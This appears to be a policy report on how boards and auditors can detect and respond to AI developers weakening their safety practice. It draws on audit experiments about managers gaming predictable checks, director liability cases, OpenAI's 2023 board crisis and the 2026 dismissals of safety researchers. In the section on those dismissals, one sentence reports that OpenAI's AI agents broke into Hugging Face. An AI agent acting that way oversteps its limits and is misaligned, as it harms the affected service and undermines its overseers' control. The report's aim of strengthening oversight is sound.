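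All three plans take the same amount of work. Under the first, managers can cut seven corners and gain 14 units at no risk. Under the other two, they do best by cutting none. The third plan is probably the most practical, because few overseers would want to leave the most dangerous part to chance.

Random checks deter managers only if the penalty for getting caught is large enough. With these numbers, cutting a corner stops being worthwhile once the chance of a check exceeds 20 percent. If managers lost only 2 units when caught, the chance would have to exceed 50 percent. The White House accord has no clear penalty, so an auditor working under it may depend on the board to impose one.

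Random checks are also hard to keep up, because they find nothing once they deter managers from cutting corners. Suppose each check costs the overseer 1 unit and prevents a loss of 10 if managers have cut a corner. An overseer who decides each time whether to check will do so only if the chance of a cut corner is above 10 percent, and managers who realise this will start cutting corners again. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the overseer checks a given part 20 percent of the time and managers cut corners there 10 percent of the time. An overseer can do better by committing in advance to a number of checks, for instance in the audit contract.

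A laboratory game supports making that commitment. Fischbacher and Stefani (2007), in *Strategic Errors and Audit Quality*, had people play managers and auditors, and sometimes added computerised auditors that always put in high effort. Audited reports were better when the computerised auditors were present. The equilibrium prediction was no improvement, because the human auditors could relax until managers faced the same risk as before. Real overseers and managers may also depart from the equilibrium, so the percentages above illustrate the logic and are not forecasts.

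The overseer must also want to find the problem. In Dassiou and Glycopantis's model, the client stays honest if the auditor gains more from uncovering a fraud than from taking a bribe to hide it. An AI developer can create the same conflict of interest without a bribe, because it chooses its auditor and can decline to renew the contract.

### Exploiting the areas that look safe

Auditors usually spend most of their time on the accounts most likely to be wrong. Bowlin (2011), in *Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk*, tested whether managers can exploit this. In a laboratory game, some participants played auditors, who divided limited resources among several accounts, and others played managers, who could override an account and misstate it. Some accounts had a high risk of misstatement even without interference from managers.

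The auditors concentrated on the high-risk accounts and neglected the low-risk ones. The managers took advantage by overriding the low-risk accounts more often than the high-risk ones. Bowlin then asked some auditors to predict what managers expected them to do and how managers would respond. These auditors devoted more resources to the low-risk accounts, whether their budget was large or small.

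Bowlin's dissertation, *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, reports that almost all of the prompted auditors' extra effort went to the low-risk accounts. This fits strategic reasoning better than the possibility that the question made auditors more careful in general. The prompted auditors also used more resources in total, so an overseer who wants to cover areas that look low-risk may need a bigger budget. The game was much simpler than an audit, and real managers may not know which accounts their auditors consider safe, though a published checklist would make that easier to work out.

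The same thing can happen when a regulator inspects auditors. *Effects of risk-based inspections on auditor behavior* (2014) found that inspections aimed at high-risk clients increased auditors' effort on those clients more than on others, and that auditors' decisions about low-risk clients got worse. If a body is set up to audit the auditors of AI developers, as Brundage and colleagues propose, it should therefore sometimes inspect audits of developers with good reputations.

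Managers can also steer auditors directly. Luippold (2009), in *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings*, gave 76 auditors the accounts of an invented packaging company that had understated its pay costs by about $450,000, just enough to beat analysts' profit forecasts. Managers told some auditors that an inexperienced person had taken over the records for property and other long-term assets. For some auditors, Luippold also planted two easy errors in those records. The table shows how many auditors found the error in pay costs, first among all 76 and then among the 65 who wrongly suspected fewer than five other areas.

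| What managers did | All 76 auditors | The 65 with few wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 29% |
| Planted easy errors, said nothing | 32% | 29% |
| Pointed to records with no errors | 24% | 7% |
| Pointed to records with easy errors | 47% | 44% |

Luippold concludes, on weak evidence, that managers can distract auditors by sending them to clean records. The drop from 32 to 24 percent among all the auditors could easily be chance. Even the drop from 29 to 7 percent in the smaller group would occur about one time in ten if steering had no effect. Leaving out auditors who made many wrong guesses could also bias the comparison, since steering may affect how many guesses they make.

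The evidence is better that the result depends on what auditors find in the areas managers send them to. In the smaller group, the difference between 7 and 44 percent was significant. Finding errors in an area that managers had called risky may have made auditors suspicious of everything else. A director whose managers volunteer a concern should look into it and then check something the managers did not mention.

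Managers can also leave things out. In *Error or Fraud?* (2020), an experiment with 58 corporate managers and 215 auditors, the managers preferred omitting a transaction to recording it wrongly. The American Accounting Association reports that the auditors saw omissions as less intentional and treated them with less scepticism. Most omissions may indeed be accidents, but managers who want to deceive can exploit that. A developer that leaves a worrying test out of its system card can likewise call it an oversight. This gives overseers another reason to list the tests they expect before reading the card.

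Managers can also sway auditors by sounding confident. Management Issues' *pulling the wool over the auditors eyes* describes an experiment in which 67 senior auditors read explanations that began with phrases like "I am absolutely certain" or "I suppose". Confident explanations led the auditors to plan fewer and less reliable tests at a high-risk company, but not at a low-risk one. Confidence is sometimes a fair sign that a manager knows the facts, but it is easy to fake, so an overseer should ask for the same records however certain the manager sounds.

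### Deterring managers with less predictable audits

Auditors may be able to prevent some fraud by letting managers know that they think strategically. Chez Sealy and Chad Simon tested this by varying what managers knew about their auditors' reasoning, according to Utah State University's *New Study Finds Audit “Signals” Can Deter Fraud Before It Happens* (2025). Managers who learned that their auditors used first- or second-order reasoning saw a higher risk of getting caught and were less likely to commit fraud than those whose auditors followed standard procedures.

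The signal also had a drawback. Managers who faced strategic auditors expected to put more effort into hiding any fraud they committed, so the signal could deter some fraud and still leave more of it undetected. Suppose the signal cut the number of frauds from 10 to 7 in every 100 companies, but better concealment cut the detection rate from 50 to 25 percent. Undetected frauds would rise slightly, from 5 to 5.25. If the detection rate fell only to 40 percent, they would drop to 4.2.

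Managers in such a study may also be responding to the suggestion that the auditors are competent or strict, rather than to the auditors' strategic reasoning. In practice, announcing a strategic approach would probably stop influencing managers if the auditors then repeated last year's tests.

Smith School of Business' *Changes in Audit Attitudes Keep Managers Honest* summarises an experiment in which Chen, Kelly and Salterio asked 171 experienced managers to imagine that their division would get a less rigorous audit than the year before. The managers then heard what auditors had done in other divisions and had a chance to manipulate their own results. Manipulation fell when auditors elsewhere had started to seek outside confirmation of what managers told them. It also fell when auditors had both tested a larger sample and been more sceptical, but not when they had done only one of these.

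One explanation is that outside confirmation is hard to fake. Another is that any change in method makes managers unsure what will come next. The researchers favour the second, because changing the method reduced manipulation even where the new method was unlikely to detect more of it. But the managers were making hypothetical decisions with no bonus or career at stake, so the experiment is better evidence about which changes worry managers than about how much fraud those changes would prevent.

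Novelty for its own sake is less useful. According to *Audit plans and fraud risk*, auditors left to decide for themselves tended to repeat last year's plan. When the case prompted them to be unconventional, they followed the unconventional plan whatever the risk of fraud. Hoffman and Zimbelman (2009), in *Do Strategic Reasoning and Brainstorming Help Auditors Change Their Standard Audit Procedures*, used a panel of fraud experts to judge how well audit managers adapted their plans to a high-risk case. Plans improved when managers reasoned strategically about how the client might be hiding something, and also when they brainstormed in groups. Doing both was no better than doing one. A board committee short of time could therefore have one member work out how managers might hide a problem, instead of holding a long meeting.

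### How companies responded to a published list and a tighter law

Evidence from real companies shows that managers respond to what outsiders measure. In 2011, two finance researchers, Loughran and McDonald, published a dictionary of words that are negative in financial documents, which investors' software could use to score the tone of company filings. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that companies whose filings attracted many automated downloads then cut back on these words, compared with negative words from an older general dictionary.

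Better news alone should have reduced these companies' use of both kinds of negative words. Gaming is therefore a likely explanation, although companies that attract automated readers may also differ in other ways, such as their spending on investor relations. The words on the list became a less reliable guide to bad news at the companies where software was reading most closely.

Managers can also game a checklist by changing what the company does. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, compared two ways of improving reported profits. Managers can adjust accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, or change real transactions, for example by offering discounts to bring sales forward or by cutting research. Adjustments to estimates increased until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the rules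 in 2002 and then fell, while manipulation of real transactions, which had been declining, rose.

This looks like substitution, but the law applied to almost all listed US companies at about the same time, soon after the Enron scandal, so companies might have become more cautious about their accounts even without it. The researchers also had to infer manipulation from unusual spending and sales patterns, and a company that cut its advertising for a good reason could look the same as one that cut it to meet a target.

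The second method can do more harm, since an optimistic estimate misleads investors, while cutting useful research also damages the company. Similarly, an AI developer whose testing time is under scrutiny could keep the full 25 days but give the evaluation team fewer people and less computing power. The warning sign would be absent, even though the tests might be worse than those from a well-staffed 15-day round. An overseer should record the tests completed and the computing power used alongside the number of days.

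Exact thresholds cause a related problem. Luippold reviews several studies in which surprisingly few companies report profits just below zero or just below the previous year's, and surprisingly many report profits just above. Honest effort to avoid a loss could explain part of the pattern, but a well-known threshold clearly affects the numbers near it. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for testing, which could similarly lead developers to report 20 days for models that need 40.

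### Which signs AI developers could alter most cheaply

The table ranks the ten signs from the working list, starting with those that managers could hide most easily without improving safety. The order is a judgement, since nobody has measured how hard each sign is to hide.

| Warning sign | A cheap way to hide it | Evidence that is harder to alter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Late or missing system card | Publish a thin card on time | Original test results, including those the card left out |
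| 2. Loosened safety framework | Write vague commitments that can be reinterpreted later | Releases that departed from the rules in force on a fixed date |
| 3. Overruled safety advice | Ask advisers to soften their advice before anyone writes it down | Confidential interviews with the advisers |
| 4. Inaccurate board reports | Leave out bad news | The internal auditor's own reports to the board |
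| 5. Shorter testing | Count preparation days as testing | Computer logs of test runs |
| 6. Late incident report | Put off deciding whether the model was involved | Records held by the organisation affected |
| 7. Staff stop raising concerns | Encourage trivial reports to keep the numbers up | A staff survey run by an outsider |
| 8. Undelivered resources | Relabel product work as safety work | Cloud providers' bills and computing logs |
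| 9. Departures of safety staff | Move other employees into the team | Payroll records and interviews with people who left |
| 10. Less access for outsiders | Admit more evaluators but let each see less | The evaluators' own account of what they could test |

The top two signs, the only ones that outsiders can reliably see, are the easiest to fake, because managers decide when to publish a system card and how to word a policy. Good writing is no longer much evidence of effort either. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) argues that generative AI has made it easy to produce impressive descriptions of a company's technology, regardless of what the technology can do. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 30,000 US company filings in which mentions of AI risk grew steeply while descriptions of what companies were doing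 about it stayed generic. Those filings come from companies in general, but a safety framework could easily have the same fault.

Overseers can still learn much more from a missing system card than from one published on time, because a company that fails to do something so easy may have a serious problem or little interest in looking careful.

Records held by third parties are harder to alter because managers would need someone else's help. This partly explains why industry figures revealed fraud better than last year's accounts did. An outside evaluator knows when it received access to a model, and a cloud provider knows how much computing power a team used. But evaluators may want further contracts from the developer, and a developer that owns its data centres has no cloud bill to compare. When there is no cloud bill, the auditor needs to take the logs directly from the system instead of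 accepting a manager's spreadsheet.

Confidential interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, such as advice that a manager told someone to tone down. Faking them would require several people to tell the same false story. Interviews work less well in a small team, where managers can guess who said what and staff may fear retaliation. The auditor should choose whom to interview, include some former staff, and not rely only on people whom managers recommend.

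Unannounced checks leave managers no time to prepare. For example, an auditor could choose a recent release at random and ask to see its test logs that afternoon. This would not help if the developer never kept the logs. The auditor also needs a contractual right of access, or managers can delay until the records are in order. If the developer can't produce the logs that day, the auditor should record that, along with the reason given.

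### What to publish and what to keep private

Publishing the checklist shows a developer what its overseers expect, and may deter managers who know somebody will look for the warning signs. It also lets employees and outside researchers point out missing signs, and helps auditors pool their results. But publishing full details of how the auditor checks each sign would show managers how to pass.

Matsuno (2025) models this problem mathematically in *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma*. An auditor and a manager must agree on the value of an asset. The auditor knows the right value, but the manager knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 9. The manager wants to report the highest value the auditor will accept, and the auditor accepts anything within 1 of the right value. The auditor's loss is the square of the error in an accepted report, or 1 for a rejected report.

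If the auditor says nothing, the manager's best choice is to report 8. The auditor has to reject that report three times out of four, and the average loss is 0.83. If the auditor reveals the exact value, the manager adds 1 to it, and the loss is always 1. Saying nothing wastes the auditor's expertise, but revealing the exact value is worse because it shows the manager how much exaggeration the auditor will tolerate.

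Matsuno's solution is for the auditor to be vague, for example by saying only whether the value is between 1 and 3, 3 and 5, 5 and 7, or 7 and 9. A manager who hears "between 7 and 9" does best by reporting 8, because a higher figure risks rejection. The auditor can always accept that report, and the same is true of the other three bands. The average loss falls to 0.33.

The model only partly applies to overseers of AI developers, because Matsuno assumes that the manager has no private information once the audit is done, whereas a developer's managers usually know more about its tests than an overseer does. Matsuno also considers regulators who test whether banks could survive a crisis. If these regulators reveal too much about their methods, banks may prepare for the test instead of becoming safer. But people trying to comply need to know what is required, and vague safety rules could leave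 a careful evaluation team guessing.

A sensible compromise is to publish the signs, explain why each one matters, and say that the auditor will make some unannounced checks. The auditor can keep private which releases, records and employees it will choose, and the exact figure that would trigger an investigation. A developer would then know that short testing counts against it, but not that 20 days is enough to avoid an investigation. Sealy and Simon's results give this approach some support, because the managers in their study responded to the auditors' reasoning without needing to know which tests the auditors would run.

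Secrecy can also protect a lax or biased auditor. A lax auditor could skip the unannounced checks and claim that they were confidential, and a biased one could raise the private threshold after seeing the results to please the developer. To prevent this, the auditor could give the board committee's independent chair a dated copy of the private plan before the audit starts, and the committee could later compare it with the checks made. The auditor should make a new selection of records for the next release, because managers will have seen which ones the last audit covered.

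## What boards and auditors do after a warning sign appears

Most research on what auditors do after finding a warning sign looks at how they change their audit programme. An auditor who suspects fraud can do more of the standard tests or choose different ones. The choice matters because managers who falsify accounts usually prepare for the standard tests.

### More hours but the same tests

In a 1997 experiment by Zimbelman, 108 auditors worked through a case, and some had to assess the risk of fraud separately from the risk of honest mistakes. Fortvingler and Szívós report in *Different Approaches to Fraud Risk Assessment and Their Implications on Audit Planning* that these auditors spent longer reading the red flags and budgeted more hours when the risk of fraud was higher. But they did not plan different kinds of test. They may not have known which tests would help, or may have thought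 changing the plan was ineffective or unnecessary.

Glover and colleagues (2003) repeated the comparison after SAS 82 came into force. This time, auditors increased their testing more when fraud risk was higher, but they still did little to change the type of test.

Records of real audits are slightly more encouraging. *Auditor identification of fraud risk factors and their impact* covers 202 audits from around the time SAS 82 took effect. Auditors changed their plans because of fraud risk in fewer than a third of these audits, but they were more likely to do so when they had documented more risk factors. The changes included adding procedures and assigning more experienced staff. The study doesn't show that the added procedures would have caught a fraud, and auditors who document more risk factors may simply be more diligent.

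Habit is one obstacle to acting on warning signs. A 1993 study by Mock and Wright found that 95 percent of audits used a standard programme, with roughly the same procedures every year, according to Enget's *Indicators of Fraud Detection Proficiency and Their Impact on Auditor Judgments* (2015). *Integration of Fraud Risk in the Risk of Material Misstatement* (2018) reports that PCAOB inspectors were still citing auditors' responses to risk as a recurring deficiency in 2016.

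### When a true warning leads to worse tests

Hammersley, Johnstone and Kadous (2011), in *How Do Audit Seniors Respond to Heightened Fraud Risk?*, found that a warning can make an audit plan worse. They asked 54 audit seniors to plan tests of a company's revenue. The case contained clues to a fraud, based on an SEC action, in which the company pushed more goods onto a few distributors than they could sell and recorded sales of goods it had not yet shipped.

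Some seniors read that the company had a serious weakness in its controls over recording revenue. The others read that the control test results were not yet available. According to a summary by Goizueta Business School, the seniors who knew about the weakness rated the risk of fraud higher, saw more need to consult a risk specialist at their firm and made more changes to the programme. Yet their programmes were lower in quality. Most of the changes were indiscriminate increases in sample size, which cost more without making the tests better at finding the fraud.

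Checking a few suspicious records can reveal more than checking many at random. Suppose a company has 2,000 sales invoices, ten of them false. A random sample of 40 has an 18 percent chance of including at least one false invoice, and doubling the sample raises that only to 34 percent. But suppose the auditor suspects the distributors and samples only from their 60 invoices from the last week of the quarter, which include all ten false ones. A random sample of 20 of those has a 99 percent chance of including at least one.

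The auditor also has to recognise a false invoice. Checking it against the distributor's order would not expose the fraud if the distributor had agreed to place that order. The auditor would be much more likely to expose it by asking the distributor whether it can return the goods, or by looking for them in the company's own warehouse.

The weakness presented in the experiment was real but unrelated to the fraud, so it may have distracted the seniors from more specific clues. The experiment didn't establish why their plans got worse. The seniors also worked alone, whereas in a real audit a manager or partner might have improved the plan. Enget notes that they had worked on an average of only 0.24 audits in which somebody found a material fraud.

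Auditors seem to do better when they have a specific theory of the fraud. Simon, in *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations on Auditors’ Identification*, found that auditors who identified more of the ways managers were likely to be cheating chose more tests that targeted the actual fraud, while those who identified more irrelevant risks chose more irrelevant tests. So an auditor should write down what might be wrong before deciding how to test for it.

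Fraud specialists may help, and Asare and Wright found that auditors were more inclined to consult one when they rated the risk higher. But the benefit looks modest. Enget describes an experiment by Boritz and colleagues in which 32 fraud specialists chose a wider range of extra procedures than 16 auditors did, and the specialists' plans were marginally more effective. Enget's own study of 40 auditors and 10 forensic professionals found that experience with fraud cases improved the changes participants made to the audit plan, but fraud certifications did not.

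This evidence is indirect for overseers of AI developers, but they could plausibly make the same mistake. A director who learns that testing took 11 days instead of 25 might ask for a longer system card and a second presentation from management. It would be more useful to ask which planned tests the team dropped, and then have someone outside the team run the one that covers the most serious danger.

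### Directors' duty to respond

Auditing standards require auditors to respond to risk. For directors, the main pressure comes from company law, particularly in Delaware, where OpenAI, Anthropic and many other US companies are incorporated.

MoFo's *Red Flags Everywhere!*, a law firm's guide for directors, explains that under *Caremark* (1996), the leading case, directors can be liable if they fail to set up a reasonable system for reporting problems or consciously ignore the red flags their system brings up. They do not have to prevent all wrongdoing.

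*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's lawsuit to go ahead. After two crashes of Boeing aircraft killed 346 people, shareholders alleged that the company's board had no formal system for monitoring aircraft safety and did not regularly hear about safety problems. A judge let the main claim proceed in 2021, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

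Both cases involved what the courts call a mission-critical risk, one central to the company's business. Dangerous model behaviour could plausibly count as one for an AI developer, though a court would have to decide.

A board's duty of oversight is hard to enforce. The judge in *Caremark* called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Shareholders have to show bad faith, not just careless or unsuccessful oversight. They also normally sue on the company's behalf, over harm to the company. If safety practice declines for two years and nothing goes wrong, there is little to sue over, and the company's losses may not reflect harm that falls mainly on the public.

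The duty also gives directors a reason to keep good records. Shareholders can often inspect board minutes before they sue, and in *Marchand* the absence of food safety from the minutes counted against the directors. MoFo advises boards to record in their minutes that directors discussed red flags, asked questions and directed action. This advice is sound and may prompt a real inquiry, but a board could also produce suitable minutes after a brief conversation in which managers reassured everyone.

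A checklist could make this incentive worse. A sign marked as present is written proof that the directors knew about it, so a cautious board might prefer to mark it as absent or unclear. Minutes would be more useful if they recorded which evidence the board requested, when it arrived, and whether it supported what managers had said.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

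Toner described the directors' reasons on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever described how the directors got much of their evidence. The table compares both accounts with the ten-sign working list.

| What the directors described | Related warning sign | What a checklist might have added |
|---|---|---|
| The board learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter | Inaccurate or missing board reports | A dated entry a year before the dismissal |
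| Altman several times gave the board inaccurate information about formal safety processes | Inaccurate board reports | A prompt to compare it with the safety staff's own records |
| Altman had not told the board about owning the OpenAI Startup Fund | None, since the list covers safety practice | Nothing |
| In autumn 2023, senior executives told directors they did not trust Altman, and supplied screenshots | Staff raising concerns | Possibly earlier interviews with executives |

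Sutskever testified that the outside directors had asked for the screenshots, and that most of them came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He put them into a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. Altman did not get a copy. Sutskever also admitted that he had believed Murati's information without checking some of it with the others involved, and said that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

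Altman has said he disagrees significantly with Toner's recollection of events. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, also rejected Toner's claims, pointing out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. OpenAI has said that Altman had no financial interest in the fund.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents for the new board. The summary OpenAI published in March 2024 says the old board had acted within its discretion but Altman's conduct did not require removal. It attributes the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also says the directors acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check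 how the firm weighed the directors' evidence.

A checklist might have brought scattered incidents together sooner, but OpenAI's directors had already concluded that they could not rely on what Altman told them. They lacked the power to make his dismissal last. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered them jobs. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

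Another problem was that the directors went from private suspicion to dismissal without an intermediate step, such as an independent inquiry with access to the safety staff's records. They acted in secret because they feared that Altman would undermine them if warned, but the secrecy left them with little verified evidence to show employees and investors who demanded an explanation. An inquiry might have produced that evidence, or shown that some of the accusations were wrong. It might also have given Altman time to organise support, so it is unclear whether it would have changed the outcome.

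### Tips from employees

The most detailed evidence in 2023 came from insiders, and the same is true of many corporate frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to work out who had first brought it to light. Some of the shares were:

| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of cases |
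|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| News media | 13% |
| Regulators outside the financial markets | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |

Employees often learn about a fraud in the course of their ordinary work, while an auditor has to go looking for it. The share of frauds credited to employees may be too low, because a journalist's story could have begun with an employee's secret tip. The researchers also credited whoever started the chain of events, which for Enron was the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee most people remember as the whistleblower.

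The table covers only frauds that came to light and leaves out tips that proved to be mistaken. It therefore gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate, and it doesn't prove that tips work better than checklists. Auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 percent after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Dyck and colleagues link this to SAS 99, but auditors also had reason to be more careful after Enron's auditor collapsed.

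Of the employee whistleblowers who were named, 82 percent said that they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties change significantly. The researchers found no evidence that the legal protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had any effect. Financial rewards may work better than legal protection. Employees uncovered 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 percent in other industries. In healthcare, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers.

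Nobody pays a similar reward for reporting that an AI developer has skipped a safety test. Overseers who want tips therefore have to rely on staff believing that they will keep their jobs and that someone will act on their report.

### OpenAI's dismissals in 2026 and California's law

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in autumn 2026. It confirmed the dismissals on 1 October, two days after signing the White House accord. All three had recently posted about AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that they allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

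OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave few specifics.

The researchers dispute this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak says the stated reason was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He says talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni, who was working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, says he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

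*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by three critics of the dismissals, gives more of the researchers' side. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and reported it within minutes. Balesni says he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone for leaking, and an employee can sincerely misjudge what a policy allows. OpenAI's board can find out much more by reading the investigation file, asking METR for its copies of the messages, and checking whether OpenAI treated similar breaches by staff outside the safety team the same way.

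Even a justified dismissal could discourage others from speaking to evaluators, which the three researchers say they fear. An outside auditor depends on candid answers from staff. Before an audit begins, the developer should therefore state in writing what its staff may tell the auditor, and the auditor should be able to show that statement to anyone it interviews.

California's law on the most capable AI models, in force since January 2026, gives whistleblowers limited protection. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report violations of this law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager,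 or a colleague with power to investigate.

A conversation with an outside evaluator such as METR is not on that list. The section also does not cover an engineer on a product team who sees a falsified test result, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

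The law helps boards in one respect by requiring large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and to brief officers and directors on the reports at least once a quarter. A director can compare those briefings with the completed checklist. If staff have reported rushed tests and the checklist shows no change in testing, either the reports or the checklist is wrong or incomplete.

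### Who must inquire, by when and with what access

An overseer who decides how to respond only after seeing a warning sign can always find a reason to wait. Auditors also know that supervisors may rate them lower for raising suspicions that turn out to be unfounded. An escalation rule reduces both problems by setting the response in advance, so that an inquiry is treated as routine rather than as an accusation.

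US securities law already requires boards and auditors to report some problems to the regulator, the SEC. If an auditor tells a listed company's board that a material illegal act has gone uncorrected, the board has one business day to notify the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor has one more business day to send its report to the SEC directly, even if the auditor resigns.

The accord's board committees could adopt a similar rule at their first meetings. The deadlines below are suggestions, since nobody has tested such a rule at an AI developer.

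| Trigger | Who inquires | Deadline | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone marks a sign as present, or a credible tip arrives | A member of the committee's own staff | 5 business days | The original records behind the sign or tip |
| The records contradict managers' explanation, or don't arrive on time | An independent director and the outside auditor | 15 more business days | System logs, outside evaluators, and interviews with staff whom the auditor chooses |
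| The inquiry finds a missing test or safeguard, or managers refuse access | The full board | 3 more business days | The inquiry's report and managers' written reply |

A model release should wait until the current stage of the inquiry is finished. Otherwise managers could launch the model first and make the inquiry pointless. If the model lacks a safeguard that the developer's own framework requires, the matter should go straight to the full board.

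In the example of the hypothetical developer whose evaluation team had 11 days for testing, managers say that automation made the tests faster. Within five days, the committee's staff member compares the computer logs with the test plan. If all 40 planned tests appear in the logs, the inquiry ends, having required little work from the committee. If only 31 appear, the auditor interviews the evaluators about the missing nine and has someone outside the team run the most important ones. The board then decides whether to delay the release based on evidence about particular tests rather than a general worry about haste.

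When the inquiry concerns the chief executive, the committee should also secure copies of the relevant records before telling the executive about it, and the board should give the executive a chance to reply before deciding. The events of 2023 suggest both precautions. If the inquiry began with an employee's tip, the committee should also keep that employee's identity from managers.

The committee could still make an exception to the rule, but it would have to record why and who agreed. Before any sign appears, the committee's charter should give it the right to see records and pause a release, and the audit contract should guarantee the auditor's access. Neither document would have stopped OpenAI's employees from threatening to leave in 2023. A board needs much less support to pause one release for three weeks than to replace a popular chief executive, which is a good reason to intervene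 early.
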